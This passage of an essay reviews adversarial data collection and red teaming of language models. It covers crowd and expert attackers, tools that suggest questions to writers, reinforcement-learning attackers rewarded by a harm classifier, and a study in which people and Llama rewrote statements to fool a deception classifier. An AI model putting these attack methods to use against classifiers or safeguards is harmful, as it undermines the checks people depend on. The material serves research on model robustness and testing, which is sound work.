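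An impossible claim therefore earns its author little, and so does an obvious one. The best strategy is to write claims that a careful reader can settle with some effort. About 80% of votes were correct. The researchers examined the 25 claims that voters most often got wrong and removed three that were incorrect. However, the players were Google employees, and strangers working for money might have found ways around the rules. The game also rewarded authors for making other people work, and gave them only a search tool to show which wording would make the evidence easy to find. This may be why models caught up with the dataset so soon.

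Games can also limit how closely writers adapt to one model. *WinoGAViL* (2022), a game of associations between words and pictures, gives players one chance to trick the model, while Adversarial NLI gives writers up to ten. The paper argues that this makes the data less dependent on the particular model, because the model serves only to motivate the player.

### Crowd workers, linguists and experts

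Better attackers raise the verified error rate, so they can be worth more per hour. The highest rate against a question-answering model comes from *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022). A team of linguists and computer scientists at the University of Texas entered a Dynabench contest to write 100 questions that a model would get wrong. They fooled it 62% of the time and came first, though the organisers had not yet validated the results.

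The team began with a list of linguistic difficulties, tried them out on the model and kept the ones that worked. One of the best was the distractor, which draws the model to another answer of the right type. In one passage, dust belts around stars are either wide, with a radius of over 50 astronomical units, or narrow, with a radius of 20 to 30 and relatively sharp boundaries. The team asked how to classify a belt with a radius of 80 to 90 and relatively sharp boundaries. The model answered "narrow belts" instead of the team's answer, "wide". The size favours "wide", but the passage mentions sharp boundaries only for narrow belts, so a strict checker might have rejected even this expert-written question as borderline.

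The team spent 5 to 10 minutes on each passage, and its success came partly from skipping some that looked unpromising. Up to about ten people worked on a question together, and they had the impression that groups did better. If each passage yields one question, a successful question would cost about $4 for one person paid $20 an hour and about $20 for a group of five. Crowd workers were much cheaper against the models of 2020. Experts become competitive when crowd workers almost always fail or when only experts can judge the answer.

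Experts can also guide crowd workers instead of writing the examples themselves. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divided 99 crowd workers into three groups. All three wrote NLI examples over five weeks without seeing a model's answers. The first group worked as usual. For the second, five linguists studied the data after each round, banned words that gave away the label, and offered $0.05 to $0.10 for meeting a challenge, such as writing a sentence that shares no words with the premise. The third group could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

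Models scored about five points lower on the data from the two guided groups, so the linguists made the examples harder. But as in the randomised study, harder examples were not enough to produce a better model. Training on them gave no better results on adversarial examples or on text from other sources. The chatroom had no measurable effect. Workers earned an estimated $16 an hour in the first round and $19 in the last, including bonuses for reliable labels. These figures don't include the cost of the linguists' time.

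A small share of attackers produces most of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues report that about 50 of some 300 workers produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's attacks. In *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, 55 of the 2,537 players wrote over 85% of the final questions, partly because the researchers kept the work of only 351 players. These figures measure output, but skill varies too. In the twenty-round study, the success rate against the unchanged model rose and fell between rounds, which Wallace and colleagues attribute to different people taking part.

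Researchers can save money by finding the productive attackers early and giving them more work, but the dataset may then reflect the habits of a few people.

### The strain of red teaming

Red-teamers who look for harmful replies have to imagine what an abuser would want, write it convincingly and read what comes back. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares this with content moderators' work, which also involves seeing disturbing material every day. Unlike moderators, red-teamers help to create the material. Someone testing for racist output, for example, may have to write as a white supremacist for hours.

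Pendse and colleagues cite interviews and press accounts in which red-teamers describe guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. They also describe moral injury, the lasting shame that can follow from acting against one's own values. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent this distress. In one experiment that Pendse and colleagues discuss, people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress even though they knew it wasn't real, though less when the character communicated only by text. This is indirect evidence about red teaming, and it doesn't show how many red-teamers suffer lasting harm.

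Anthropic's experience was better. Ganguli and colleagues consulted professionals who deal with online abuse, warned workers about the content and let them choose topics they could tolerate. In surveys and informal feedback, workers said that they enjoyed the task and reported no significant negative emotions. But people who disliked it could stop after one task, so those who stayed probably found it easier than most people would. The findings may not apply to contractors who do the work full time on assigned topics.

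*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists similar protections, along with regular breaks, the right to opt out and checks on people's mood. Pendse and colleagues draw further protections from the practices of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and other professionals. They note that confidentiality rules can keep red-teamers from talking about their work, and that many are not regular employees and may lack health benefits that cover therapy.

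Some of these protections affect the data as well as the budget. If attackers can avoid upsetting topics, the dataset will have fewer examples on those topics, which may be one reason DeepMind's Sparrow improved so little on stereotypes and insults.

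## How far can machines replace or assist human adversaries?

Human-written attacks become expensive when almost every attempt fails. *Models in the Loop*, which shares several authors with *Beat the AI*, tried to lower the cost by giving writers a program that suggests questions.

### Suggestions for writers

The writers tried to fool an ELECTRA model trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA and machine-written questions. The model led Dynabench's question-answering leaderboard at the time. Writers without help fooled it with only 1.86% of their questions.

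When writers had help, they highlighted an answer in a Wikipedia passage and pressed a button to get a question from a generator, a language model trained to write a question for a given passage and answer. They could accept the question, edit it, ignore it or ask for another. In some conditions, the program also suggested the answer.

The researchers varied the generator's training data (SQuAD, AdversarialQA or both) and whether the program suggested the question the generator rated most likely, the one ELECTRA answered worst, or the one ELECTRA was least confident in answering. These variations and two unassisted groups made twenty conditions. The researchers randomly assigned workers to conditions, collected 2,000 validated questions in each, and trained a new ELECTRA model on each set.

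The table shows six of the conditions. The last three columns give the new model's F1 on two AdversarialQA tests and on a standard collection of twelve question-answering datasets.

| Writers' task and help | Seconds per question | Fooled the model | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa | Twelve datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no help | 57.2 | 0.63% | 28.3 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
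| Standard, likeliest questions | 37.5 | 0.62% | 25.3 | 20.3 | 53.6 |
| Standard, hardest questions | 55.6 | 4.02% | 26.1 | 20.0 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial, no help | 61.5 | 1.86% | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial, likeliest questions with answers | 38.5 | 5.63% | 40.3 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| Adversarial, hardest questions with answers | 44.2 | 9.46% | 36.2 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

The generator in the last two rows was trained on AdversarialQA. Most of the time saved in those rows came from the suggested answers. Writers took 54.2 seconds when they were given the most likely questions but no suggested answers.

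The median time to produce one confirmed error fell from 81 minutes without help to 11 minutes in the last row. Writers asked for fewer than one suggestion per question on average, so they must have written some questions without any.

The effect on the trained models is less impressive. The best assisted sets raised F1 by 6.1 points on the questions written against BERT and by 3.8 on those written against RoBERTa. On the twelve datasets, none of the 18 assisted sets matched the score of 58.8 from training on unaided writers' adversarial questions. The generator behind the best results was trained on AdversarialQA's training questions, so its suggestions probably resembled the test questions in style as well as difficulty.

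The writers in the third row weren't trying to fool a model, yet with hard suggestions they fooled ELECTRA more than twice as often as unaided adversaries did. Their questions were still much worse training material. The randomised experiment had also found that whether a question fools a model is a poor indicator of its value for training.

### A person who steers

In AdaTest, a tool by Ribeiro and Lundberg, a language model proposes topics and test sentences, and a person judges the target model's answers. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a later version, AdaTest++, with a visible tree of topics, separate suggestions for new topics and a "not sure" button. In one example, a user tests a sentiment classifier on sentences about people's jobs and opens a branch for sanitation work. The classifier fails four of the six tests saved there because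 it treats some of these jobs as negative.

The survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024) reports that AdaTest made users five to ten times as effective at finding bugs and helped them fix bugs without introducing new ones. The second claim matters more here, because retraining on attacks often fixes one error but introduces another. People contribute mainly by deciding which topics are worth testing. For example, a program can write many sentences about sanitation workers once someone suspects that the classifier might be biased against them.

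### Imitating earlier attacks

A trained generator can also write adversarial questions on its own. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* trains one on AdversarialQA's 30,000 training questions and 10,000 from SQuAD. Another model picks likely answers in a passage, and the generator writes a question for each. Six question-answering models then try to answer the question. If at least five give the intended answer, the program keeps the question. Otherwise, if at least two give the same answer, that answer replaces the intended one. If no two answers match, the program discards the question.

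A filter of this kind is necessary because some generated questions are invalid. For example, one passage names the actors who have played the Master, a villain in *Doctor Who*. For the answer "Derek Jacobi", a generator trained on questions written against BiDAF produced "Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor?", which names the wrong character and gets the order of the actors wrong. In samples of 30 questions, between 70% and 77% of those from generators trained only on adversarial data were valid, compared with 93% when the training data included SQuAD. But the filter uses agreement among models as its test of correctness, so a question that misleads two of the models in the same way can enter the training data with their wrong answer.

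Machine-written questions alone didn't quite replace human ones. A RoBERTa model trained only on filtered machine-written questions scored 2.2 F1 points below one trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA when tested on questions written to fool BiDAF. The gap was 6.6 points on questions written to fool BERT and 8.3 on those written to fool RoBERTa.

They worked better as an addition. The researchers trained four RoBERTa models and randomly assigned each new crowd worker to attack one of them. Workers earned $0.20 per question plus $0.50 for each confirmed model error, and could write at most 50 questions. The last column averages the workers' individual success rates, so that a few prolific workers don't dominate the result.

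| Training data | F1, written against BERT | F1, written against RoBERTa | New attackers' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| Plus AdversarialQA | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| Plus 314,811 machine-written questions | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| Plus 1.5 million more, on other passages | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

The human adversarial questions raised scores on stored attacks by more than 20 points but lowered new attackers' success rate by only about three points. The first batch of machine-written questions added only four or five points on stored attacks, but it halved the new attackers' success rate and improved results on nine of the twelve outside datasets. This is good evidence that machine imitations can make human attacks more useful, though the generator needed tens of thousands of human questions to learn from.

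### Attacks without new human examples

Red teaming needs many attacks, so it is an obvious place to replace people with machines. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a prompt, the target chatbot replies, and a classifier scores the reply for harm. That score is the attacker's reward. As in Anthropic's harmlessness training, the model is also penalized for moving too far from the original model, which should discourage it from repeating a single trick.

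A recent pipeline for natural language inference also removes people from label checking. In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show a Llama 4 model two existing examples of each label, then have it write a hypothesis for a given premise and label. They keep the hypotheses that a RoBERTa model gets wrong and that three other language models all label as intended. They tried two ways of choosing the examples, generated about 30,000 candidates with each, and kept 6,637 and 5,991.

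A program then sorts these errors into clusters, which may correspond to problems such as negation or numbers, and chooses which clusters to train on. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm picks among options and learns from the rewards which are worth picking again. The reward after each retraining is

$$G=\Delta_{\text{rob}}-\beta_f\,\Delta_{\text{forget}}-\beta_c\,\Delta_{\text{cost}}$$

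where *Δ*<sub>rob</sub> is the gain in accuracy on a set of hard validation examples, *Δ*<sub>forget</sub> is any loss on ordinary ones, *Δ*<sub>cost</sub> is the share of the data budget used, and the two *β*s are weights. A cluster that makes the model more robust but damages its ordinary performance therefore earns little. All the clusters chosen in a round receive the same reward, however, so a useless one can get credit for a useful one's effect.

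Kazoom and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI, from 75.0% to 81.0% on Adversarial NLI and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MNLI. The starting accuracies look wrong. A small RoBERTa trained on SNLI shouldn't reach 75% on Adversarial NLI when the original RoBERTa, trained on Adversarial NLI itself, averages 56%, and T5-XXL, a far larger model, scores 58% in the same paper's table. The MNLI baseline looks suspiciously low, since a classifier that never sees the premises scores about 53%. The gains may be real, but one can't compare them with other results on these tests.

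The main results also don't show what the bandit adds. With the best mixture of data, however, requiring all three judges to agree added about one point on SNLI and two on each of the others.

*Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (Chen, Aranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop to retrain a detector of malicious prompts. The loop starts from a collection that includes attacks from public hacking contests.

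### People and programs against the same target

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), 43 crowd workers and four attack programs tried to change a RoBERTa sentiment classifier's answers on the same 170 film reviews by replacing individual words without changing each review's sentiment. Other people then rated the results.

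| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Successes that kept the sentiment | Queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

People were worse than all the programs at preserving a review's sentiment. They fooled the classifier with a valid review in roughly 28% of cases, compared with about 92% for TextFooler. Their changes also read no more naturally than those of most programs.

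Mozes and colleagues stress that people needed few queries, 10.9 on average. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the count leaves out the queries the interface needed to highlight the words that most influenced the classifier, about one for each word in the review. People also took an average of 111 minutes for four reviews, although the times varied enormously and probably included breaks. A computer can usually send several hundred queries to a small classifier in far less time.

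Programs are well suited to replacing words one at a time. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) set a freer task. Attackers rewrote whole statements to make truthful ones seem deceptive, or the reverse, without changing their meaning. The target was a classifier that judges with 78% accuracy whether a personal account is truthful or deceptive. Attackers had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's confidence after each. The researchers collected 330 attack sequences from people and 330 from Llama 3.3, an open language model that had outperformed two other open models in a trial.

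After exclusions, 223 human sequences and 278 from Llama remained. The counts below follow from the published success rates.

| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that passed as truths | 69 of 131 (52.7%) | 145 of 160 (90.6%) |
| Truths that passed as lies | 48 of 92 (52.2%) | 5 of 118 (4.2%) |
| Average attempts to reach the best result | 4.45 | 3.04 |

The overall success rates, 52% and 54%, don't show how uneven Llama's results were. It was excellent at disguising lies but nearly useless at altering truths so that the classifier would disbelieve them. If a developer retrained the classifier on Llama's successes, about 97% of the new examples would be disguised lies, so the classifier would get almost no training on the altered truths it mistakes for lies.

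The wording of the attacks suggests why. According to one theory of deception, people describing real events give more sensory detail than liars do and use fewer words about thinking. Human attackers adjusted both features to suit their goal. Llama shifted them towards truthfulness even when it was supposed to make a statement sound deceptive. Much of its success with lies didn't depend on adversarial instructions. When simply asked to paraphrase lies, it got 35% of them past the classifier, compared with 54% on its first attempt with adversarial instructions.

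The exclusions favour people somewhat. Independent readers found that human rewrites changed the original meaning more than Llama's did, so Pfründer and colleagues dropped the 70 worst, along with 37 sequences from inattentive participants. They dropped 52 of Llama's for being too short but none for changing the meaning. If every excluded sequence counts as a failure, people succeeded in about 35% of sequences and Llama in about 45%. People also cost more. At £9 an hour and a median of 26 minutes, each valid human success cost roughly £11.

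Llama 3.3 is much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, and it received no examples of successful attacks. A better model, or the same one trained as an attacker, might learn to make truths sound false. The study also covers only one classifier, so people may have found that classifier's quirks rather than general signs of lying.

### What people still contribute

People are still useful for judging labels, although they aren't reliable when they write the attacks themselves. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) had 378 adults read texts altered by nine attack programs. They gave the official label to 72% of the altered texts, compared with 89% of the originals. For two of the programs, agreement was only 50% to 60%, close to guessing. Without a check, many of these altered texts would teach a model the wrong answer. Language models can do some of the checking, as in Kazoom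 and colleagues' pipeline, but using three judges won't catch a wrong label if all three have the same blind spot.

People also have an advantage in inventing new kinds of attack. The emoji attacks on the hate-speech classifier began when researchers decided to require emoji, and experienced red-teamers used conversations of several turns to break chatbot defences that had stopped most automated attacks. A generator trained on earlier attacks is unlikely to produce a new kind. But individual human attackers often repeat themselves, so the advantage depends on recruiting a varied group or giving people new instructions.

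The case for keeping people is strongest in testing. The two RoBERTa models trained on machine-written questions scored within a point of each other on all the AdversarialQA tests, yet new attackers fooled one of them 8.8% of the time and the other 12.3%. The stored tests came from the same project as the questions the generator was trained to imitate, so they were poorly suited to revealing what the generator had missed. When a generator already has a stock of human attacks to copy, a developer who can afford only a few hundred more would probably do better to test the retrained model with them than to train on them.
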